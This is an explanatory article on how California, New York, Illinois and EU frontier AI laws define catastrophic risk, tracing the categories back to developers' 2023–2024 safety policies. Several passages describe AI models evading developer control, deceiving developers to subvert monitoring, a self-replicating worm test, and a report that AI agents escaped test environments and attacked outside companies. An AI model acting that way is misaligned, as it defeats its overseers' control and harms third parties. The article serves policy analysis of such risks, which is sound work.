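# How frontier AI laws define catastrophic risk: from developers' weapons, cyber and autonomy categories to statute

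## What the frontier AI laws require, and what a risk definition does in them

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. As of December 2026, the main ones in the United States and Europe are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) and part of the EU AI Act. New York lawmakers rewrote the RAISE Act in March 2026. The EU AI Act is a much broader regulation, but it includes a few duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable such models.

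The three state laws all rest on the term "catastrophic risk," which they define in almost identical words. The definition is narrower than the everyday meaning. It can cover a model that guides someone through making a nerve agent, but it excludes one that spreads persuasive falsehoods widely during an election, however many votes they change. Most of what a developer must publish, report or refrain from claiming depends on whether a danger meets this definition.

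### Who the laws cover and who enforces them

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A client alert from the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its initial training. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and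 has heavier duties.

Training compute is only a rough proxy for danger. As of October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the new law's threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the thresholds.

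New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois acts a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else. The three acts differ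 mostly in dates, agencies and deadlines.

| Instrument | Takes effect | Who receives reports | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
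| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

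In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the state penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can seek them in court.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can designate other models too. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. For models already on the market in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Companies can show compliance by signing and following the voluntary Code of Practice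 for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, or they must show it by other means. Signatories must always assess four specified systemic risks, which partly overlap with the American list.

### What depends on the definition in SB 53

The term catastrophic risk would matter little if it appeared only in the opening definitions of the act. It recurs in the clauses that tell developers what to do:

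- A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which the act defines as the company's protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover ten topics. They include the thresholds at which the company judges that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside testers, and the dangers of using its own models internally. If the company changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.
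- When a large frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.
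- No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.
- Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, a category that depends in part on the definition of catastrophic risk.
- A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act.

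A legal hook is a duty, report or penalty that applies because a harm falls within a law's definition. SB 53 attaches all three to catastrophic risk.

Suppose a large frontier developer finds, while testing a new model, that it gives expert-level guidance on growing and releasing a dangerous pathogen, well beyond anything in public sources. The company must measure the result against its published thresholds and apply the mitigations its framework promises. When it releases the model, it must publish a summary of the assessment. If staff already use the model in-house and the company has assessed the danger of that use, it must also send the state a summary of that assessment. The company risks a penalty if it announces that the model lacks this ability, and a safety researcher who takes the test results to the attorney general is protected from retaliation.

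Suppose instead that the tests show the model gives worse career advice to women than to men. None of these provisions applies, but anti-discrimination law might, since the duties in SB 53 are in addition to those in other laws.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower statute in place for other employees.

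A few duties do not depend on the definition. Every frontier developer must publish a new model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a statement of who owns them and to pay a share of the regulator's costs.

### The definition in outline

In California a risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and meets two further tests. What a frontier developer does with a frontier model (building, storing, using or deploying it) must threaten to contribute materially to harm of a certain scale, and the harm must come about through certain conduct by the model. The scale is reached when a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes property damage or losses above $1 billion. The conduct has to be one of the following:

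1. The model provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. The model evades the control of its developer or its user.

The act excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the amended New York act repeat all of this nearly verbatim.

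A risk counts as catastrophic only if the potential harm is large enough and the model's conduct is on the statutory list. If the worst a model could plausibly do is steal $20 million on its own initiative, the risk doesn't qualify because the loss is too small, even though the conduct is listed. A model whose bad forecasts could lead a bank to lose $2 billion doesn't qualify either, because giving bad forecasts is not on the list. Since the definition concerns risk, a company may have a catastrophic risk to manage before anything has gone wrong. Whether that risk is "foreseeable" and "material" is a matter of judgment, and the developer judges first because it runs the tests and sets the thresholds.

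### Critical safety incidents

Incident reporting has its own definition, also in common to the three states. A critical safety incident is any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
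3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out does not count.

The threshold of 50 people does not apply to stolen weights or loss of control, where a single injury is enough. Deception of the developer requires no injury. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says that the law sets a high bar and describes reportable incidents as those involving deaths, injuries or a materialized catastrophic risk. That description omits the deception clause, but the clause has enough conditions to keep the bar high. A model that breaks into another company's servers may not count as a critical safety incident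 if it doesn't deceive its developer, hurt anyone or cause a catastrophe. In 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked outside companies, and in September Newsom ordered state agencies to propose an expansion that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

### Disclosure, not a ban on risky releases

None of the three state laws forbids a company to release a model that it considers dangerous. The statutes list the topics that a frontier AI framework must address, and the company decides what to promise under each. A developer can face a penalty for falling short of ambitious promises, while one that promises little and keeps its word appears to comply. New York's original RAISE Act did bar large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", an earlier term for much the same idea as catastrophic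 risk. According to Cooley, the March 2026 amendments removed that prohibition and a yearly audit requirement.

Lawmakers deliberately limited what SB 53 requires. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing such laws, argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to know which rules will work, but that waiting could leave the public exposed. It argues that the act mainly produces evidence, since companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and government bodies check the claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the center-right think tank AEI, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules.

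California's SB 53 is weak on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, acknowledges that the act binds companies to their own commitments but objects that the state has no systematic way to tell whether they keep them. Enforcement would have to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the act largely supports this criticism. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries, but the act gives it no power to inspect a developer's tests.

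Illinois has partly filled the gap. From 2028, a large frontier developer there must hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor assesses whether the company has substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure requirements. The company still decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

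The EU regime is stronger. The AI Act makes mitigating systemic risks a duty in its own right, and the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California may move in that direction. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Newsom presented recommendations for state-set baseline standards, independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Enacting them would take new legislation.

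## The risk categories in developers' policies of 2023 and 2024

The conduct on SB 53's list (help with CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, evasion of control) closely resembles what AI companies had listed in their own policies about two years earlier. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a developer policy, a voluntary document stating which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Each company chose its own categories.

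### The three lists

Anthropic (2023) went first, with version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. It named two sources of catastrophe. The first was misuse, in which people deliberately use a model to cause large-scale harm, for instance with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. The second was autonomy and replication, in which a model that can spread and act by itself might go against the intentions of its designers or users and cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted. The policy covered only disasters that a model directly causes. Anthropic dealt with misinformation, bias and toxicity in other work, and it set aside "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", though it called them important.

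OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, has four tracked categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI had already given nearly the same list in its update for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn. Each category has risk levels from low to critical. A model reaches medium on persuasion if its writing convinces people about as well as a typical newspaper op-ed, and high if it matches a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. At critical, it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest.

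OpenAI said it wanted the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. For operational efficiency and to keep the list short, it grouped some risks together, placing deception under persuasion and automated AI research under autonomy. It called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns".

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) followed on 17 May 2024, covering four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) warned that a model good at AI research could help others build models with the other dangerous abilities, or could speed up AI progress until nobody could manage it. A model reaches the lower of the two thresholds in this domain if it could,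 for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory. It reaches the higher threshold if it could automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human staff.

| Category | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes, starting with biology | Yes | Biological only; the rest left for later |
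| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes, including self-replication | Yes, including self-replication | Yes, but only as misuse |
| Persuasion | No | Yes | No |
| Automated AI research | Only as a guess about a future level | Inside autonomy | Yes, as its own domain |

All three companies listed biological weapons, cyberattack and autonomy, but they defined autonomy differently. Anthropic's category included danger from a model that no one is misusing. DeepMind's covered a bad actor who exploits a model that can rent hardware and run more copies of itself. DeepMind left "misaligned AI", meaning systems that act against people, as a possible addition to later versions. OpenAI's category covered both dangers, because autonomy lets people run misuse that adapts and resists shutdown, and a model would need it to copy itself out of the company's control.

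### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of measured model ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards. The three companies describe the procedure differently, but it has four basic steps.

1. **Name a threat.** Anthropic's version of this step asks who might attempt what kind of attack, with which goals, methods and targets, and how likely and how damaging the attack would be.
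2. **Find the model ability that the threat needs.** DeepMind traced the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and then looked for the minimum ability a model must have to play a part. Many biological threats are out of reach for amateurs because they lack knowledge, so the ability that matters is filling in that knowledge.
3. **Test for the ability.** The comparison is with what people can already do using search engines and textbooks. The improvement that the model adds is called uplift.
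4. **Tie a safeguard to the result.** If the model passes the test, the company tightens security around the weights, restricts access, or delays training or release.

For biology, OpenAI sketched an experiment in which scientists with doctorates write instructions for developing a dangerous agent. Some have only a search engine, and others have a search engine and a GPT model. If the group with the model does not succeed more often, that counts as evidence of low risk.

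Anthropic's placeholder test for autonomy had five tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a worm that spreads a working copy of a language-model agent to poorly secured machines on a test network. The evaluators then shut down the original machines and checked whether a copy was still running. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, because Anthropic expected that a developer could easily improve a 10% success rate. Passing half the tasks, in practice three of the five, would meet the threshold.

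Developers need to test models early and often because the models improve during training. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly the computing power that the same result would have needed without better training methods), and also every three months. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. Suppose the dangerous level is 60 units and the warning level is 10. A model tested at 9 units would not trigger the warning, but the next test would come at 36, still below 60. DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase, and OpenAI at every twofold increase.

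The companies differed more on the fourth step. Anthropic committed to pause training if a model came close to the next level before the safeguards were ready. Based on scores with safeguards in place, OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. OpenAI could therefore still deploy a dangerous model if it judged the safeguards good enough. DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or add further protocols such as more precise tests.

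A poor test score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody can currently put an upper bound on what a generative model can do. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may also score poorly by refusing tasks it can do, so the company planned to run its autonomy tests on versions that would not refuse.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, announced the first model to meet the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that reaching the threshold called for stronger safeguards.

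### Which dangers the method can catch

Capability thresholds work best when a company can find the danger by testing one model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had concentrated on the sources of catastrophe that it thought would arise first and "for which we expect to be able to design reasonable assessments".

A developer can check before release whether a model has knowledge relevant to bioweapons. Testing the model cannot show whether it would cause mass unemployment, because that would depend on how many employers adopted the technology, what it cost them and how governments responded. Some risks that the companies take seriously are also hard to test for. Anthropic, for example, noted that it is difficult to predict what a large group of cooperating AI systems could do.

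Testability doesn't explain every omission, though. A developer can measure bias in a single model, for example by giving it identical job applications under different names. Anthropic left bias out because its policy dealt only with the most extreme AI risks. Bias also has no obvious level at which a company should stop, because it doesn't necessarily grow as a model becomes more capable.

Persuasion is an intermediate case. OpenAI proposed measuring how far model-written articles shift people's political beliefs compared with human-written ones. This can measure the effect on individual readers, but the framework's high level concerns influence over a whole country, and estimating that from the effect on individuals takes a lot of guesswork. OpenAI later made measurability an explicit condition. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*,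 the 2025 version counts a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible.

There is a good argument for being this selective. A company can't keep a promise to act when a model crosses a threshold if nobody can tell that it has. But being selective also makes the lists a much better guide to what companies could test for in 2023 than to which harms from AI will be largest.

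### Earlier papers and government commitments

The companies drew on ideas already in circulation. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Anthropic, published *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. The paper argued that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and for any tendency to use them harmfully, and let the results guide training and release. It listed nine dangerous capabilities. Five of them (cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and manipulation, self-proliferation and AI development) cover every row of the table above. The list also included political strategy, which none of the three companies made a category.

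Two of the paper's co-authors helped shape the policies. Paul Christiano was developing the idea of a responsible scaling policy with ARC Evals, a testing group that later became METR, and Anthropic credited both him and the group. Allan Dafoe helped write DeepMind's announcement.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, was aimed at governments. It defined frontier models by their potential for capabilities that could severely threaten public safety. Its examples were help for non-experts with biological or chemical weapons, tailored disinformation, offensive cyber capabilities, and evasion of human control through deception. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement powers for regulators.

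The same month, seven companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to test their models, with outside help, for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, and dangers from tool use and self-replication. They also agreed to test for societal risks such as bias and discrimination, and separately promised to prioritize research on them. Anthropic and OpenAI both mentioned the White House commitments in their policies, but neither set a capability threshold for bias or discrimination. Both therefore chose to omit these harms, having agreed a few months earlier that they deserved testing.

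The next international agreement was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, four days after DeepMind published its framework. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider those risks intolerable without adequate mitigation. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments don't specify which risks are severe, so a company could meet them with almost any list of risks it could defend.

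### How the lists have changed

All three companies have since revised their categories. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reduced the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, nuclear and radiological dangers, long-range autonomy and self-replication became research categories, for which the company was still developing threat models and tests. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and demoted self-replication to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. It rewrote the whole policy as version 3 in February 2026. The July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes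 settings, and automated research in key fields. It no longer has a separate threshold for cyberattack. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) widens biosecurity to cover all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, keeps cyberattack, includes harmful manipulation, and replaces the separate autonomy domain with one that combines misalignment and machine learning research. All three companies now have a threshold for automated AI research, which only DeepMind had treated as a separate domain in 2024.

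Anthropic also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. In 2023 it promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Its 2026 policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not. Crossing a threshold therefore no longer guarantees a pause. Anthropic argues, perhaps rightly, that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework.

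The companies now keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and also addresses the EU Code, so it covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as CBRN and cyber risks. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in the Responsible Scaling Policy and addresses California's definition elsewhere.

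## How the categories entered US law

The first US government document with a list like the companies' was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, six weeks after Anthropic published its policy. State legislators then spent more than two years writing and revising their own lists, changing the conduct covered at almost every step.

### The executive order of October 2023

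Biden's order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". Under its definition, such a model is trained on broad data, mostly without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and safety. The order gave three examples:

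1. The model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons.
2. It enables powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets.
3. It permits the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Until the department wrote its own criteria, the reporting duty applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure the state laws now use.

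SB 53's three items cover these subjects in the same sequence as the executive order, but only the CBRN items match closely. A model that helps a human hacker fits the order's cyber example but falls outside SB 53, which counts a cyberattack only if nobody meaningfully supervises the model. SB 53 also adds four crimes that the order doesn't mention, and it counts any evasion of control, whether or not the model deceives anyone.

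The two lists also have different purposes. Biden's helped define which models counted as dual-use. Its examples followed the words "such as", so officials could have treated a model as dual-use because of some other grave danger, whereas SB 53's list is closed. Biden's list also didn't need to cover every harm from AI, because other parts of the order dealt with workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

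### SB 1047 and its open-ended clause

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) analyzes the version of 20 March, in which the key term was "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to bring about any of four harms, and if doing so would be significantly harder without such a model:

- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, with mass casualties;
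- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that autonomously does something that would be a crime if a human did it;
- other comparably severe threats to public safety and security.

The condition about difficulty expresses the companies' notion of uplift in legal terms. A developer that could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety, was exempt from most of the bill's duties.

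The crime item was new, as none of the three companies had defined a danger in terms of crime. It has an obvious appeal to a legislature, because a penal code already defines which acts are serious wrongs. The list no longer included evasion of control, so a model that escaped its developer's control would have counted only if it then caused one of the listed kinds of damage.

Before the legislature finished passing the bill on 29 August 2024, its drafters replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covers attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives "precise instructions" for, so it would have included an attack by a hacker who followed the model's plan step by step. It also covers any offense in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if the model acts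 with limited human oversight.

Loss of control reappeared in the reporting requirements. Developers would have had to report a model that autonomously did something no user had requested, or whose weights escaped, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The drafters treated such events as warning signs of catastrophe rather than as catastrophes themselves.

The final version of SB 1047 kept a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" as severe as the listed ones. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an open-ended clause would have left them unsure which releases were legal. Commenters on *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how broadly courts could read the clause. One thought a court could read it however seemed politically convenient, and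 another was confident that judges would keep to the words. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind. On that reading, the clause might have covered an attack on a dam by some unlisted means, but probably not mass unemployment.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### The first RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it defined critical harm, but with a shorter list. The harm had to result from a CBRN weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime under New York's penal law. As in SB 1047, the crime had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

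The drafters left out the catch-all, the separate cyber item and evasion of control. A cyberattack that a model carried out unsupervised would probably still have counted, since breaking into computers is a crime in New York, but one that a person directed with a model's help would not have.

### The drafts of SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and amended it repeatedly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, analyzes the version of 8 July. That draft had a separate definition of "dangerous capability", the capacity of a model to do any of four things:

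1. provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
2. conduct or assist in a cyberattack;
3. commit extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention;
4. evade the control of its developer or user.

A catastrophic risk was then a risk of large-scale harm "involving a dangerous capability". The list of these capabilities was closed, like New York's, but it was the first since the executive order to include evasion of control as a separate item.

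At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to amendments that would have used the separate definition. They would have required developers to publish their thresholds for dangerous capabilities as well as for catastrophic risks, and to notify the attorney general when a model first crossed certain thresholds.

By 5 September the separate definition of dangerous capability was gone, and its contents had moved into the definition of catastrophic risk. Under the July text, a model that could extort money from people by itself would have had a dangerous capability, even if it could extort only a few thousand dollars at a time. Under the enacted law, the company has to ask whether that ability could lead to a catastrophe, and if it couldn't, the ability triggers no duty. The enacted text, reproduced by AGORA, requires thresholds only for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and developers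 need not notify anyone when a model crosses one.

The items also became narrower. Assisting in a cyberattack no longer counts. The model has to carry out the attack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, a standard very close to the one New York's legislature had adopted in June. Murder or assault replaced "a serious or violent felony", which in California includes arson and kidnapping.

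The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill again for a hearing on 11 September and included the merged definition among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Its justification for the list of categories had hardly changed since July. The committee still argued that launching a large cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist and that a frontier model can now write the malware. That argument supports covering unskilled attackers who use a capable model, but the September text had just removed them.

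There is little public record of this change. The amendments had been in print for less than a week when the committee held its hearing. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, limited testimony to two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

### New York's rewrite and Illinois

In 2026, New York's legislature repealed its 2025 article and enacted California's definition in its place. The findings in the text published by the New York State Senate also copy a sentence from California's. California's legislature had declared a concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", followed by examples. New York's version is nearly identical but ends at "catastrophic risks".

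New York's 2026 version added evasion of control and a named cyberattack item, and narrowed the crimes it covers to four. An unsupervised model that burned down a warehouse district would have met the 2025 conduct test, because arson is a crime under the penal law. Arson is not one of the four crimes, so under the 2026 version the same fire would count only if it also involved a cyberattack, one of those crimes or evasion of control. Illinois then adopted California's list almost word for word in July 2026.

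| Text | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack | Unsupervised crime | Evading control | Other harms | Added or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by deception or obfuscation | Yes | Starting point |
| SB 1047 draft, March 2024 | Yes | On critical infrastructure | Yes | No | Yes | Crime added, evasion lost |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Yes | On critical infrastructure | Yes | No | Yes | Help with cyberattacks narrowed to precise instructions |
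| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Yes | Only as an unsupervised crime | Yes | No | No | Cyber item and catch-all lost |
| SB 53 draft, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, including assistance | Yes, fewer crimes | Yes | No | Cyber item and evasion added |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Yes | Only if unsupervised | Four crimes | Yes | No | Help with cyberattacks lost, crimes narrowed |
| New York rewrite, March 2026 | Yes | Only if unsupervised | Four crimes | Yes | No | Against New York's 2025 text: cyber item and evasion added, crimes narrowed |
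| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Yes | Only if unsupervised | Four crimes | Yes | No | No change from California |

### The California Report and the negotiations

In his veto message, Newsom did not dispute SB 1047's list of harms, but he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Taken literally, that was a request for a law regulating how people use AI, which would have covered harms very different from weapons and cyberattacks, but SB 53 did not take that approach.

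After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report mainly influenced the law's methods, which were public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. On which dangers to address, it advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines.

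The Assembly committee presented SB 53's list as an application of that advice. It argued that each item had required expert-level knowledge before frontier models. This fits nerve agents and computer worms. It fits theft and assault badly, since neither has ever required expertise, and it doesn't fit evasion of control at all, because no earlier technology had to be kept from evading its developer. Most of the list also predates the advice, since it was already in SB 1047 a year before the report came out. The marginal-risk argument therefore looks more like a defense of an inherited list than the basis for choosing its items.

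Some of the act's wording may come from the report. Wiener's statement to the committee quotes the report on evidence of severe harm such as "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". The legislature's finding in SB 53 lists the same three examples in the same order.

SB 53's finding mentions malicious uses and malfunctions but leaves out systemic risks. Systemic risks arise from widespread reliance on AI models, and include labor market disruption, market concentration, single points of failure, and damage to privacy and the environment. Both of the committee's analyses had summarized a scheme that divides AI risks into all three classes. The committee credited the scheme to the International AI Safety Report, an international expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and not to the California Report. The International AI Safety Report's summary listed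 large-scale labor market effects among emerging risks, alongside hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but SB 53's finding omits them.

The two remaining classes also lost most of their contents. The committee's examples of malicious use included voice-cloning scams and the manipulation of public opinion, and its examples of malfunction included bias and false output. It also wrote at length about persuasion, including a secret experiment in which chatbots posed as people on Reddit to change users' minds. None of this is on the list. The findings impose no duties, so adding systemic risk to them would not by itself have created any. But courts use findings to interpret unclear clauses, and these findings give little support to a broad reading.

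Companies and trade groups sought changes to other parts of these bills. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* traces the most significant amendment to SB 1047 to a request from Anthropic. That amendment stopped the attorney general from suing until a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. On SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the exemption for small developers, the penalties, the reporting schedule and the whistleblower rules. The excerpts of their letter in the September analysis contain no objection to the list of conduct.

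The legislature sometimes sided with the opponents against the working group. The group had favored independent assessment, but the September amendments removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030. It had also cautioned against generic thresholds based on developer size, but the bill's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. The record doesn't show who asked to remove the phrase "assist in a cyberattack".

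### Did the laws codify company policies?

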